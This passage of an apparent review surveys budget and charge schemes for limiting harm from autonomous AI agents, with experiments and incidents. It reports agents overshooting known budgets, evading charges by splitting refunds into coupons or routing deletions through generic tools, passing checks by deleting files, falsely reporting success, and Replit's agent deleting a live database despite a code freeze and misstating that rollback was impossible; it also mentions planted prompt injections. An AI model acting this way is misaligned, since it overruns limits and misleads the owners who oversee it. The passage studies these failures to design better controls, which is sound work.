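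Mohammadi and Bindschaedler distinguish a guarantee about declared charges from one about actual losses. The total of the declared charges never exceeds the budget, whatever the prices are. This follows by induction because every reservation leaves the total at or below the limit, and a confirmation only moves a charge from one column to another. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler call this bound unconditional, but it still requires a ledger that is consistent across all machines, reliable identification of each agent, charges from a trusted source, and a system that never counts the same confirmation twice. The actual losses stay within the budget only if the prices are also right.

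The budget also resets after a set period, much as a supervisor refills an energy tank. A daily limit of $250,000 therefore allows $1.25 million over five trading days. Purchases that a person approves as exceptions count against a separate allowance, so they add to that total.

Percentile charges can miss rare, large losses. Suppose an action has a 4% chance of losing $10,000 and otherwise loses nothing. Its 95th percentile loss is zero, so the agent can repeat it without limit. After 100 independent repetitions, the chance of at least one loss is 98%, and the expected total loss is $40,000. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler note that the scheme could instead use expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases. For the worst 5% of cases, the charge would be $8,000 per action.

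### CASEL and expected harm

A language model may propose a harmless search in one step and an irreversible transfer in the next. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that decides how much scrutiny each proposed step needs. The program can execute the action directly, check it, try it in an isolated copy, ask the user what they meant, request approval or decline. An optional ledger limits the harm expected from the actions the program executes directly.

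Let $F_t$ be 1 if the action at step $t$ is wrong and 0 otherwise, and let $c_t$ be the harm it would then do, on a scale from 0 to 1. $D_t$ is 1 if the program executes the action directly, and $\bar r_t$ is the charge. $\mathcal G_t$ stands for everything known when the program makes its decision. The proposition has two conditions. The charges for directly executed actions must never add up to more than the budget $B_H$, and each of these charges must be at least the expected harm given what is known:

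$$\mathbb E[c_tF_t\mid\mathcal G_t]\le\bar r_t .$$

The expected total harm from these actions is then at most $B_H$. The proof takes one line:

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t D_tc_tF_t\Big]=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t D_t\,\mathbb E[c_tF_t\mid\mathcal G_t]\Big]\le\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t D_t\bar r_t\Big]\le B_H .$$

The first equality follows from the tower property, because averaging the harm expected at each step over all possible histories gives the overall average. The inequalities use the two conditions in turn.

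Suppose the budget is 0.08 and each action has a 2% chance of doing harm of 0.5. Each action has an expected harm of 0.01, so the budget allows eight actions, with a total expected harm of 0.08. But a single failure does more than six times that much harm, and the chance of at least one failure in eight actions is about 15% if failures are independent. As in constrained reinforcement learning, the guarantee limits the average harm over many runs, and any single run can exceed the budget.

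The proof does not require failures to be independent. If one hidden flaw made all eight actions fail together, and nobody noticed until afterwards, the expected harm would still be 0.08, but with a 2% chance of total harm of 4, fifty times the budget. If the program detected the first failure, it would have to raise the later charges for the proposition to hold.

Estimates that are right on average can still fail the condition on charges, because many individual estimates are too low. In the simulation of the ledger, the charge was below the true expected harm in 54% of directly executed steps. The ledger also leaves out harm from actions that went ahead after a check or an approval. The CASEL paper calls the result "conditional accounting, not a reliability guarantee".

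### Pricing an action against a safe default

Insurers charge for the risk that a decision adds. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) applies this idea to individual actions by comparing each one with a safe default. The default might be to save a draft instead of sending an email, or to record a request to delete a database table instead of deleting it. The contract fixes these defaults in advance, so the agent's operator cannot later choose a riskier one to make an action's added risk look smaller.

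The charge for action $a$, which Chen calls a toll, is

$$c_t(a)=\rho_t\big(L^{\text{do}(a)}\big)-\rho_t\big(L^{\text{do}(a^0)}\big),$$

where $L^{\text{do}(a)}$ is the final loss if the agent takes the action and $L^{\text{do}(a^0)}$ is the final loss if it takes the safe default. Both assume the same rule for later actions. $\rho_t$ is a risk measure, which turns an uncertain loss into a single number. If the result is negative, the toll is zero.

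Chen's main example of a risk measure is entropic. Over a single step it is

$$\rho(L)=\frac1\gamma\log\mathbb E\big[e^{\gamma L}\big],$$

where a larger $\gamma$ gives more weight to large losses. Consider an action with a 1% chance of losing $10,000 and a safe default that loses nothing. The expected loss is $100. The toll is about $170 if $\gamma$ is 0.0001 per dollar and about $5,400 if it is 0.001. The 95th percentile would be zero. Someone has to choose $\gamma$, and that choice can change how many such actions a budget allows by a factor of thirty.

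Nobody can compute the exact toll for every action, so the program uses an upper estimate. It allows an action only if the estimate fits within the remaining budget, then subtracts the estimate from that budget. Chen proves that if every estimate is at least as high as the true toll with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true tolls of the executed actions add up to no more than the starting budget with at least that probability. The result covers tolls, which measure risk in advance, not actual losses.

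The companion paper, *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026), does cover actual losses. It requires the amount reserved for each step $s$ to cover that step's additional loss with probability at least $1-\alpha_s$. If the $\alpha_s$ add up to at most $\alpha$, the total loss stays within the total reserved throughout the run with probability at least $1-\alpha$, because the chance that at least one reserve is too small is at most the sum of the chances for each step. This holds even if losses are correlated, but the reserves must be generous. For a 95% guarantee over 100 actions with equal $\alpha_s$, each reserve must be sufficient with probability at least 99.95%.

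Splitting is an obvious way to avoid a charge that rises with size. In the *Foundations* paper, Chen prevents it by basing the charge on the running total. If $E$ is the total so far and $\Delta E$ is the amount an action adds, the charge is

$$\Phi(E+\Delta E)-\Phi(E)$$

for a fixed non-decreasing function $\Phi$. When the charges are added up, all the intermediate terms cancel, so only the first and last totals matter. For example, let $\Phi(E)=E^2/10{,}000$, in dollars. A refund of $1,000 then costs $100 from the budget, and so do ten refunds of $100 in the same account. If the agent can open ten separate accounts, each refund costs only $1 and the total falls to $10. Chen notes this limitation and suggests combining accounts under common control.

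### The harm-per-charge bound

A simple inequality connects these proposals. Suppose an agent takes actions with charges $c_1,\dots,c_n$ that do harm $h_1,\dots,h_n$. If the total harm $H$ is at most the sum of the separate harms, and each action does at most $k$ units of harm per unit charged, then a budget $B$ gives

$$H\le\sum_i h_i\le k\sum_i c_i\le kB .$$

CASEL's proposition is a version of this with $k=1$ and expected harm in place of actual harm. In the purchasing example, the company could lose up to the full $50,000 on an order charged at $26,000. That makes $k$ about 1.9, so a budget of $250,000 limits the loss to about $481,000.

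The weakness of the bound is that $k$ has to cover every action available to the agent. Suppose an agent has a budget of $100 and no action does more than $2 of harm per dollar charged. Then $k$ is 2 and the total harm is at most $200. If the owner adds a file deletion tool that charges $1 per deletion, and a deletion can do $10,000 of harm, $k$ rises to 10,000 and the limit rises to $1 million. A single deletion can then do fifty times the harm that the old limit allowed, while using only $1 of the budget.

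Charging $10,000 for the deletion would bring $k$ back to 2, but the agent could then never delete that file on a $100 budget. Another solution is a separate limit of one deletion, which the resource vector in Agent Contracts can express. The worst case is then $10,000 for the deletion plus $198 for everything else. The earlier example of a robot releasing a latch has the same problem. The robot spends 0.1 J and a falling weight gains 2,000 J, which is 20,000 times as much.

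An action with no charge is worse still, because if it does any harm, no value of $k$ is large enough. *Insuring Every Action* sets the charge at zero for refunds below a fixed cap. With a cap of $50, an agent could issue 10,000 refunds and pay out $500,000 without using any of its budget, unless the program recognises them as parts of a larger payment, which one step in the design is meant to do. Returning charges to the budget can have the same effect. If cancelling a booking costs $30 but the ledger returns the booking's whole charge, the agent can book and cancel a thousand times, lose $30,000 and still have its full budget.

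### Where the bound fails

Token counts are a poor measure of harm. A command that deletes a folder might take 20 tokens, whereas a harmless report takes thousands. A token budget does limit the bill for running the model. At $10 per million tokens, a budget of 100,000 tokens caps the bill at $1. Limits on attempts, calls and running time also control the cost of the computation but do little to restrict what the agent does with it.

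Actions can do more harm together than the sum of the harm each does alone. Deleting a database might cost $10 if a backup exists, and deleting the backup might cost $10 if the database exists, but deleting both could cost $10,000. *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) argues that individually safe agents can be unsafe together. It cites experiments by Kothamasu and colleagues in which language models refused 88% to 96% of harmful tasks, but only 6% to 17% when the tasks came as separate, harmless-looking parts.

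Charging each action for the harm it adds, given the actions already taken, would solve the problem. In the example, the first deletion would cost $10 and the second $9,990, which add up to the true loss. CASEL's condition requires this kind of pricing, because the expected harm at each step depends on what happened before. Such pricing is difficult because the service that sets the prices has to identify which combinations of actions are dangerous, including those that involve other agents.

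For agents that can write and run code, nobody can perfectly calculate how much of the budget each action should use. Franco and Gershenson prove that no algorithm can predict in every case whether an agent will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. Cautious estimates are still possible. When Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's scheme cannot identify an action, it deducts the largest amount assigned to any type the action might be. The bound still holds if the list of types is complete, but this approach may block a lot of useful work.

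Correlated agents fail differently. In the purchasing example, the losses do add up, but a shared event can make every price too low at once. The company normally recovers an average of 75% of an order's value. If the price alert cuts this to 25%, nine orders of $50,000 lose an average of $337,500 in total, although the ledger shows only $234,000. A pricing service that detects the change can raise the charge for later orders, but not for those already placed.

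### What physics supplies

Energy is conserved, so each joule that leaves a robot's tank enters the arm and then goes into friction or whatever the arm touches. No such law applies to harm; deleting the only copy of a file, for example, destroys its value without a matching gain anywhere else. The conservation law in Agent Contracts is a rule for dividing up allowances, and it holds only as long as the software enforces it.

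The designer of a robot arm also has a complete list of places to measure, because the motors can deliver energy to the arm only through the joints. There is no comparable list for a software agent with general access to a computer. The agent can send messages, start a program that keeps running after the agent's session ends, or persuade a person to act. Bhardwaj and colleagues assume that a worker can change nothing outside its own folder, but in one of their tests an agent wrote its work to a different folder and reported success.

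A neural network can change the measured work of a motor only by changing the torque or the movement, but a software charge often depends on information that the agent can influence, such as its description of an action. CASEL allows the failure estimate to use the internal state of the model whose actions are being evaluated. Training that model to get more actions approved could therefore lower the estimate without making the actions any safer.

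### Building ports in software

The best reply to these objections is that engineers can create the missing ports. For example, an agent with a $100 prepaid card cannot spend a 101st dollar, because the card company keeps the balance and checks it before each payment. Money that leaves the card arrives in another account, so for direct spending the card comes close to being an energy tank.

Chen's *Insuring Every Action* extends this to other actions. The model never holds passwords for the database or the payment service, so even if it is confused or manipulated, it can only propose actions. The program prices each proposed action and checks the price against the budget. If enough is left, the program reserves the charge and issues a signed permit for that exact action. The model cannot issue permits. A separate program carries out the action only if the permit is valid and the relevant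 data have not changed since the program set the price.

A sandbox, an isolated copy of a computer system, removes ports instead of metering them. If the isolation works, an agent that has only copies of files and no network connection can at worst ruin the copies and waste computing time. Nobody has to predict what its code will do. The limit lasts only until someone copies the results into the real system, so that transfer is the port that needs checking.

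Artificial ports solve much of the measurement problem, but they do not set $k$. An agent could spend $20 of its prepaid balance on a defamatory advertisement, and the damages could be far greater. Chen's guarantee also does not cover stolen passwords, hidden channels or a compromised program at the point where actions take effect.

The method works best when an agent's job needs only a few ports, each with a known worst case. If a customer-service agent can only issue refunds from a prepaid account of $500, the company cannot lose more than $500 in refunds, whichever model runs the agent. If the agent can also send emails, it might promise a customer something that costs far more, which the refund budget doesn't limit.

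## Experiments with budgets on software agents

Some tests of budgets on software agents measure how many tokens, calls or minutes an agent uses under a limit, and how much worse its work gets. These tests ran real language models and counted what they used. Others measure harm, such as money lost or database tables deleted. They mostly rely on losses that the researchers assumed, so their figures should be treated with more caution.

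### The Agent Contracts experiments

Ye and Tan tested their contracts in four experiments with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash models. In the largest, one agent wrote code for 70 programming problems and a second agent tested and reviewed it. The pair attempted each problem twice, once with a contract and once without. Under the contract, they could use up to 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision, and their prompts showed how much they had used. Without it, they had no token limit and up to six rounds.

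The contract cut average token use by 90%, from 34,606 to 3,461. The variance fell by a factor of 525, so the standard deviation fell from about 73,000 tokens to about 3,200. Without a contract, the standard deviation was about twice the average, so a few very long runs probably account for much of the reduction.

The pairs solved 42 problems without a contract and 37 with one. Ye and Tan report that this difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.13), but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss of that size. The experiment also changed the token limit, the round limit and the prompt at once. The average run under contract used only 7% of its tokens, so the token limit can rarely have stopped a run. The round limit and the prompt probably caused most of any real loss.

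In the second experiment, researcher, analyst and writer agents shared 100,000 tokens on each of 50 topics. Ye and Tan report zero conservation violations, meaning that the agents' allowances never added up to more than the total. This confirms that the program divides the budget correctly, but it is weaker evidence about consumption, because one agent used 56,000 tokens when its allowance was 40,000. The quality of the reports varied 26.7 times less with contracts, but only 1.4 times less if one failed run is excluded from the comparison group.

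The other two experiments were smaller or simpler. In one, agents with limits used 23% fewer tokens on 24 crisis messages, with no detectable drop in quality, while one agent without limits kept evaluating its draft and never submitted it. In the other, a fast setting with no extended reasoning and a 30-second limit solved 70% of 50 logic puzzles, and a slower setting with a 90-second limit solved 86%. In the fast setting, 26% of the runs timed out. If timeouts counted as failures, they account for 13 of that setting's 15 failures.

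### Budgets stated only in the prompt

Because the contracts both stated and enforced their limits, the results can't show which of the two mattered. Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, separated them. Their agent received a faulty program, returned a corrected one, learned how many hidden tests it passed, and could try again up to ten times. The main experiment used 136 problems, a budget of 1,532 tokens and an open model with 30 billion parameters. Each condition had 544 runs:

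| Condition | Runs that solved the problem | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No budget | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| Budget stated but not enforced | 76.5% | 9,281 |
| Budget enforced but not stated | 53.5% | 630 |
| Budget enforced, with an unrelated sentence in the prompt | 60.7% | 602 |
| Budget enforced and stated | 57.9% | 609 |

When nothing enforced the budget, agents that knew about it used six times the stated amount on average. In 121 of the 544 runs, they continued until they reached a hidden safety limit of 40,000 tokens.

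Enforcing the budget worked, but it lowered the success rate by 20 percentage points. It also cut the tokens used per solved problem from 13,720 to 1,179, so whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how harmful a failure is.

As a placebo, some agents were given an unrelated sentence saying only that the task was one item in a batch of automated evaluations. This raised the success rate by 7.2 points over silent enforcement. Stating the budget raised it by 4.4 points, which would have looked like a benefit without the placebo. Compared with the placebo, stating the budget lowered the success rate by 2.8 points, with a confidence interval from 6.2 points worse to 0.7 better. Showing a countdown of remaining tokens on every turn did not help noticeably either.

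The budget covered roughly two attempts, which left the agent little to plan. Longer tasks and stronger models might give a different result, but other studies also find that agents exceed limits they know about. Ye and Tan cite earlier work on "token elasticity", the tendency of models to overshoot a tight budget given in the prompt. *When Local Guarantees Do Not Compose* (2026) reports that language-model agents released plans above a money limit in 15% to 30% of cases. The plans were only slightly too expensive, and a check on the same data the agent had used to tune its plan could not detect the excess. A check on fresh data removed these plans, but also most of the agents' other plans.

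*Agent in a Bottle* (2026) describes agents that try to turn their own abilities into programs that use few resources. When the researchers left the budget in the prompt but stopped ending runs that exceeded it, some agents produced much better programs. Those agents had been losing work because they kept poor track of how much of the budget they had used.

### Agents that can see what is left

An agent may do better if it can see its remaining budget throughout the task. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) adds a short report of each tool's used and remaining budget to every round. According to Ye and Tan's summary, a larger tool budget did not improve performance by itself, but agents that could see their budget made good use of a larger one. This seems to conflict with Nabi and colleagues' finding that a countdown did not help. A likely reason is that an agent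 with only two attempts at a repair has far fewer choices to make than one with many searches left.

Training can also help agents manage a budget. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) reports that agents shown their total and remaining budget during training learned to adjust how much they used. They combined more calls into one step when steps were scarce, and they adapted to budgets outside the range they had trained on. Without such training, models struggle to divide a budget sensibly, as *R³-Bench* (2026) found by giving each model one budget for a whole set of problems.

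Agents misjudge how much budget they will need. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded five models as they worked, then replayed each run and asked the same model at every step how much more budget it would need to finish. The tasks included puzzles, web searches, software repairs and a simulated warehouse with limits on money, time and space. Every model underestimated more often than it overestimated on every task. In runs that failed, the models still rated success as likely after using 60% of the budget.

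Stopping a run as soon as the model predicted that it would fail saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 points. An agent's own forecasts can therefore save tokens within a budget, but they are far too optimistic to replace the budget.

### Fifty purchasing agents with one shared tolerance

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler built the most detailed test of harm, a simulation of their purchasing example, with its fifty agents, $50,000 caps and $250,000 tolerance. The median order is about $15,000. With the chosen settings, the agents propose about 24 orders in ordinary trading and another 125 in a burst after a price alert.

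With only individual caps, losses exceeded the limit in all 300 runs and averaged 2.4 times the limit, or about $600,000. With the shared budget, losses never exceeded the limit and averaged 0.48 times the limit. Zero failures in 300 runs puts the true failure rate below about 1.3%, assuming the world works exactly like the simulation.

When the fleet grew to a thousand agents, losses reached 48 times the tolerance under individual caps but stayed near 0.48 times the tolerance under the shared budget. Both figures follow almost directly from the settings. The 48 is the 2.4 for fifty agents multiplied by twenty, because the fleet was twenty times as large. The 0.48 is the average loss of 25% divided by the charge of 52%, a ratio that always results when the ledger is full. The simulation therefore illustrates the need for a shared total, but the factor of 48 isn't an independent measurement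 of the danger.

An attacker can try to avoid a cap by splitting one large transfer into many small orders. Individual caps let a whole $1.5 million transfer through, which raised total losses to 3.9 times the tolerance. The shared budget let $459,000 of it through, regardless of order size, because splitting a transfer doesn't change its total charge against the budget. Those orders would still use about $239,000 of the budget and leave almost nothing for legitimate purchases. Restricting each agent to 5% of the budget reduced the attacker's total to $200,000, and the overall limit held when 40 agents worked together.

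Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also tried a circuit breaker, which halts all purchases once the observed losses reach the limit. With instant information, losses ended at 1.03 times the limit. A delay of 50 time steps lasted as long as the whole burst, so the orders had already gone out before the breaker could halt them. Losses then reached 2.2 times the limit, hardly better than with no shared control.

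The shared budget also blocked a lot of business. It let through all routine purchases before the burst but only 14% of those during it, although the simulation assumes that buying after the alert made sense for each agent. The burst left the budget empty, so routine purchases had to wait for the next reset. When an approver could grant a limited number of exceptions, 93% of later purchases went through, but approved exposure rose by $75,000.

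Average losses were less than half the tolerance, so an owner might want a larger budget. But losses exceeded the tolerance in some runs once the budget passed about 1.5 times that amount.

### Wrong prices and shared shocks

All these results assume correct charges and independent losses. The bound on real losses failed often when Mohammadi and Bindschaedler dropped those assumptions, even though the ledger never went over its limit:

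| Change to the simulation | Runs with losses above the tolerance |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Every charge is half what it should be | 32% |
| The budget is twice the tolerance | 33% |
| Colluding agents label final transfers as refundable | 77% |
| The alert cuts average recovery from 75% to 25% | 59% |
| The same, with new prices after five time steps | 39% |

Halving the charges and doubling the budget give nearly the same result because both let twice as many orders through. Setting the charges too high or the budget too low is safer but blocks more orders. With charges four times too high, the program allowed only 5% of the proposed value.

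The last two rows matter most because the alert alone made every price too low, without anyone making a mistake or cheating. New prices helped only if they came almost immediately, and correcting them ten steps late was no better than not correcting them at all.

To see whether real agents act together, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler examined 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks. One benchmark plants malicious instructions in the material that agents read. When agents with different tasks met the same planted instruction, an average of 84% took the same external action. This is good evidence that a shared trigger can set off many agents at once. However, the recordings contain no losses, so they can't be used to measure how far the recovery rate falls when this happens.

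### The CASEL ledger

CASEL, the program that decides how much scrutiny each action needs, has an optional ledger of expected harm. Zhang, Shen and colleagues tested it on simulated tasks of 20 actions each, 6,000 tasks for each of 20 random seeds. A task counted as harmful if at least one failed action had serious consequences. The last three methods in this table used the same amount of computation:

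| Method | Tasks completed | Harmful tasks | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 29.5% | 32.8% | 0% |
| Strongest checks for the actions most likely to fail | 48.8% | 14.8% | 6.9% |
| CASEL without the ledger | 47.0% | 7.0% | 8.7% |
| CASEL with the ledger | 45.8% | 11.8% | 4.3% |

Choosing which actions to check by their likely harm, rather than by their likelihood of failure, lowered task success by 1.8 points and halved the share of harmful tasks. Adding the ledger lowered task success further and raised the share of harmful tasks. Once the ledger's budget was full, even low-risk actions late in a task had to go through extra checks, which used computation that riskier actions needed. The ledger halved the number of requests for human approval, but at an equal number of approvals, the versions with and without the ledger caused about the same harm. Zhang, Shen and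 colleagues leave the ledger out of the default design.

The ledger also did not keep harm within its budget. Harm from directly executed actions exceeded a budget of 0.04 by 10% and a budget of 0.08 by 2%, because many charges were below the true expected harm. The ledger leaves out actions that went through a check or an approval. These caused about as much harm as the directly executed actions, so total harm averaged 0.167 with a budget of 0.08.

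The whole comparison depends on the researchers' assumptions about how well the checks work. In the simulation, human approval removes 96% of failures and a sandbox trial removes 85%. When the researchers made every check half as effective, the share of harmful tasks for CASEL without the ledger tripled to 21.0%.

### The actuarial runtime in four environments

Chen tested the runtime from *Insuring Every Action* on a database, a refund simulator, and recorded runs of retail and airline customer service agents. The tests don't measure how many tasks the agents completed. They measure released authority, which is the share of consequential actions that the program allowed, weighted by type. For three environments, this can be set against the loss that remained:

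| Environment | Budget | Authority released | Loss, as a share of the loss without a budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 400 | 63% | 17% |
| Refunds | 700 | 77% | 49% |
| Retail | 500 | 45% | 44% |
| Retail | 1,000 | 88% | 88% |
| Airline | 1,000 | 50% | 49% |
| Airline | 2,500 | 79% | 79% |

In the retail and airline recordings, a budget reduced losses only in proportion to the work it blocked. This partly results from the test's design, because Chen estimated losses from the charges of the actions that went ahead, whether or not they were mistakes. The refund simulator does distinguish wrongful refunds from legitimate ones, and it also counts a loss for refusing a legitimate request. In the simulator, a budget of 700 released about as much authority as a fixed cap on each action, but the loss was $147, compared with $287 under the cap. That is the paper's best evidence that a budget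 can stop more harm than useful work, but it comes from five invented scenarios.

The database tests replayed 360 sequences of actions that three language models had proposed. Without a budget, the average loss was about $1,075. A budget of 6,250 units reduced it to $227, and no agent destroyed a table. At 6,500 units, 53% of the sequences included a destructive action and the average loss was $947. Deleting a table required about 6,400 units, so a 4% increase in the budget allowed it. When one action requires far more units than the rest, the budget works like a permission for that action, and a small error in the number of units assigned to the action can remove most of the protection.

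Chen also let three models propose changes to a live database in two tasks. In one, the table they had to retire was still in use. A budget of 500 units necessarily prevented all loss in 30 runs, because the harmful actions required thousands of units. With 6,500 units, two of the models deleted the table in all five runs, and the third, DeepSeek-V3.1, did so in two of five. Both tasks were designed to lead the models into harmful actions, so the test doesn't show how much useful work the lower budget would have blocked.

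Attempts to get around the charges succeeded against an earlier version of Chen's rules. The program blocked a $500 refund, which had a charge of 675 units, but allowed ten $50 coupons, which had no charge. The revised rules base the charge on the running total and calculate it for the whole set before the first coupon goes out, so the program now blocks the coupons as well as the refund. In another test, an agent sent a command to delete a table through a general-purpose database tool. The program charged 230 units instead of 1,000 and ran the command. The revision recognises the commands used in the test, but not every command that could do the same damage.

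### What simulated losses can show about real agents

Simulations are useful for finding ways a safeguard can fail. One plausible counterexample refutes the claim that a budget on charges always limits losses, and the shared fall in recovery rates is one. CASEL's ledger also performed badly, in a simulation its own designers had set up. This is a reason to doubt it elsewhere, although it might do better with a different mix of actions.

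The shared budget's success in simulation is limited evidence that it would work at a real company. It kept losses within the tolerance because the charges came from the same distribution as the losses. A company would have to estimate that distribution, and the rare events that matter most are the hardest to estimate. The failure rates of 59% and 77% also depend on the numbers chosen for the simulation, so they don't predict how often a real budget would fail.

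Simulated agents also don't react to refusals. In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's model, an agent doesn't look for another route after an order is refused. In Chen's live test, the models averaged between 1.0 and 2.4 further proposals after the first refusal. A persistent agent might find an action with too low a charge, as happened in the coupon test, and a simulation with random proposals would miss this.

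Better evidence would come from records of what companies recovered after agents made mistakes, including on days when many agents failed at once. Zhang, Shen and colleagues planned to use public benchmarks to measure how well real checks and reversals work, but had not yet done so.

### Limits that the software did not enforce

A budget can also fail because the program never applies it. All 69 loops in the catalogue by Bhardwaj and colleagues had a time limit, but their software checked it only between attempts. Their tests did not reveal the defect because the demonstration worker finished an attempt in 0.4 seconds, far below the limit.

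The defect hid another mistake, a time limit that was too short. Most of the loops allowed 60 seconds for ten attempts and reserved part of that time for a handoff note. But agents from four providers took a median of 48 seconds for a single turn, and the slowest took 271. Bhardwaj and colleagues report that enforcing the limit would have stopped every run with a real agent partway through its first attempt. They then raised the limit to 90 seconds per attempt, plus the time reserved for the note.

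One way to check that tests cover a limit is to delete the code that enforces it and see whether any test fails. With the time check removed, a run with a 2-second limit lasted 60.1 seconds, and a new test detected the overrun. This kind of check takes little effort and would work for any of the budgets in this section.

The limit on attempts worked in tests with a scripted worker, where the number of attempts matched the prediction in all 13 cases and never exceeded ten. Another rule, meant to stop a loop after several attempts that change nothing, did not work in an earlier version. The program compared each result with a snapshot from the start of the run, so after one change, every later attempt appeared to have changed something.

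A loop also depends on the gate that determines when the work is finished. Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 gates in their catalogue that accepted work even when the item they were supposed to check was missing, so an agent could pass by deleting a file. After repairs, the gates rejected all 209 deliberately damaged results in the original test set, but they missed a new kind of damage 23.3% of the time.

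Other teams report similar errors. *Concordat* (2026), which describes software for dividing budgets among agents, reports that version 0.0.3 ignored an exhausted dollar budget. That version also let a parent agent increase its own allowance by giving a helper a negative amount. The next version fixed both errors.

The timing of the budget check matters even when the code works as intended. *Token Budgets* (2026) compares several safeguards on live models. A gateway that received the price of each call only afterwards overshot its limit by the cost of the call that crossed it, while a program that reserved the money before each call blocked that call.

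## What incidents with deployed agents show about limits

Incidents with deployed agents involve real losses, whereas simulations have to assume how much harm an agent's mistakes do. In two well-known cases, an agent destroyed data with very few commands, so a cap on calls or spending would not have helped. In two others, an agent ran up a large bill that a spending cap would have kept small.

### The deleted production database

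In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. By SaaStr's account, the agent deleted the app's live database after nine days and more than 100 hours of work. The database held 1,206 records on executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and had repeated this to the agent eleven times in capital letters. The freeze existed only in those messages, because Replit's platform had no way to enforce one. The platform also used a single database for both development and live data. Lemkin's team hadn't realised this, so they didn't know the agent could alter customer data at any time.

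A cap on calls or spending would have stopped the deletion only by luck, because a budget large enough for 100 hours of programming almost always has room for one more database command. But a freeze is a simple budget that allows zero changes until the owner lifts it. A program outside the agent could have enforced it by holding the database password and refusing every change.

A charge for irreversible loss gives a less obvious result. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, would not work. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data, Fortune (2025) reports. The Stack notes that Replit's quick-start guide already described rollbacks, which undid database changes along with everything else done since the saved state.

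The remaining loss was therefore the work done since that state, the disruption and Lemkin's time. A pricing service that accounted for rollbacks might have set a low charge and allowed the deletion, while one that relied on the agent's false account would have set a high charge. The safest rule is probably to treat a deletion as permanent until someone has tested the backup.

The agent's explanation of the incident is also weak evidence. According to Fortune, the agent "admitted" to panicking when database queries came back empty, and apologised for destroying "months of work", although Lemkin's project was nine days old. A language model can produce a plausible explanation of its behaviour even when that explanation is false. A log of the commands the agent ran would be better evidence.

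Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded with limits that the platform enforces. According to Replit's current documentation, a published app has a production database separate from the development one. On some older set-ups, the owner has to create the production database in the publishing settings. Publishing also applies structural changes in the development database to the production database, so an owner needs to check that step.

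Replit also saves the database's contents at each checkpoint, and a user can restore them with one click. These backups reduce the loss from a deletion, while the separate database makes a deletion of live data less likely. Masad also announced a mode in which the agent can only discuss plans. SaaStr welcomed it but doubted that it would truly enforce a freeze.

### The erased drive

In November 2025, Tassos M, a photographer in Greece, was using Antigravity, Google's coding tool, to build a program that sorts photos by rating. He told The Register that the agent tried to clear the project's cache, a folder of temporary files, but that its command erased his whole D drive (*Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence*, 2025).

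How-To Geek's *Google Antigravity IDE deleted someone's entire drive* (2025) identifies the command as `rmdir`, which removes a folder. The deletion bypassed the Recycle Bin, and Tassos could not recover the files. He had copies of most of them on another drive.

Tassos had switched on Turbo mode, which lets the agent run commands without asking for approval. Requiring approval might have saved the drive, but he is not a developer and might have approved a command he couldn't understand.

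A cap on calls would not have helped, because one command did the damage. Nor would a spending cap, since deleting files costs almost nothing. A charge for irreversible loss would have stopped the command only if the program had based the charge on the command's effect rather than the agent's stated purpose. The charge should be close to zero for clearing a cache and large for erasing a drive, so the program would have had to work out which folder the command targeted before running it.

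Restricting the agent to the project folder would have been simpler, because the program would not have needed to assign an energy amount to any action. The Register likewise recommends running such tools in locked-down environments.

### Two runaway bills

Ye and Tan open their paper with the story of a $47,000 bill. Two agents reportedly kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days before anyone noticed. A spending cap would have stopped them, but the story is too poorly sourced to count as evidence. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) points out that it comes from GetOnStack, a company that was promoting software to prevent such failures. The story's weekly costs of $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400 also add up to only $25,658.

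A similar case with a better source appears in *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security company, Mandiant, based on its own fieldwork. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) summarises the case. A financial company's agent corrected anomalies in its accounts and could write directly to its billing databases. When a corrupted entry made a formatting tool fail, the agent kept trying to fix the error. It made more than 15,000 paid API calls in under an hour, ran up a bill of about $50,000 and disrupted live transactions. The company is anonymous, so outsiders cannot check these figures.

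Churchill blames the lack of a limit that would have halted the agent. The calls cost about $3.33 each on average, so a cap of 500 calls would have stopped the loop at roughly $1,700. If the calls were evenly spaced, that would have taken about two minutes. A $100 spending cap would have stopped the loop after about 30 calls, but a one-hour time limit would not have stopped it.

A low cap would have shortened the disruption to transactions, but the agent's first few calls could have changed a billing record before the cap stopped it. Preventing that would have required a separate limit on changes to the databases.

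In the second case, in May 2026, someone gave an agent full access to an Amazon cloud account and a deadline for scanning DN42, a hobbyist computer network. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*, a detailed first-hand account by the network engineer Lan Tian (2026), describes how people in the network's chat channel deliberately wasted the agent's resources, including data traffic that Amazon charges for. The operator shut the agent down after 24 hours and received a bill of $6,531.30, an average of about $270 an hour.

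A spending cap would have limited this bill even though outsiders were trying to raise it, because the cap counts all spending, whoever causes it. A cap on the agent's calls would have been less reliable, because an agent can rent a server with a single call and the server keeps costing money after the call ends. Enforcing a spending cap therefore requires shutting down the servers as well as the agent, or reserving the servers' full cost in advance.

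In both cases, a charge for irreversible loss would have worked much like a spending cap. Money spent on computing is lost unless the provider refunds it, so the charge for each purchase is its price.

### Limits in current agent frameworks

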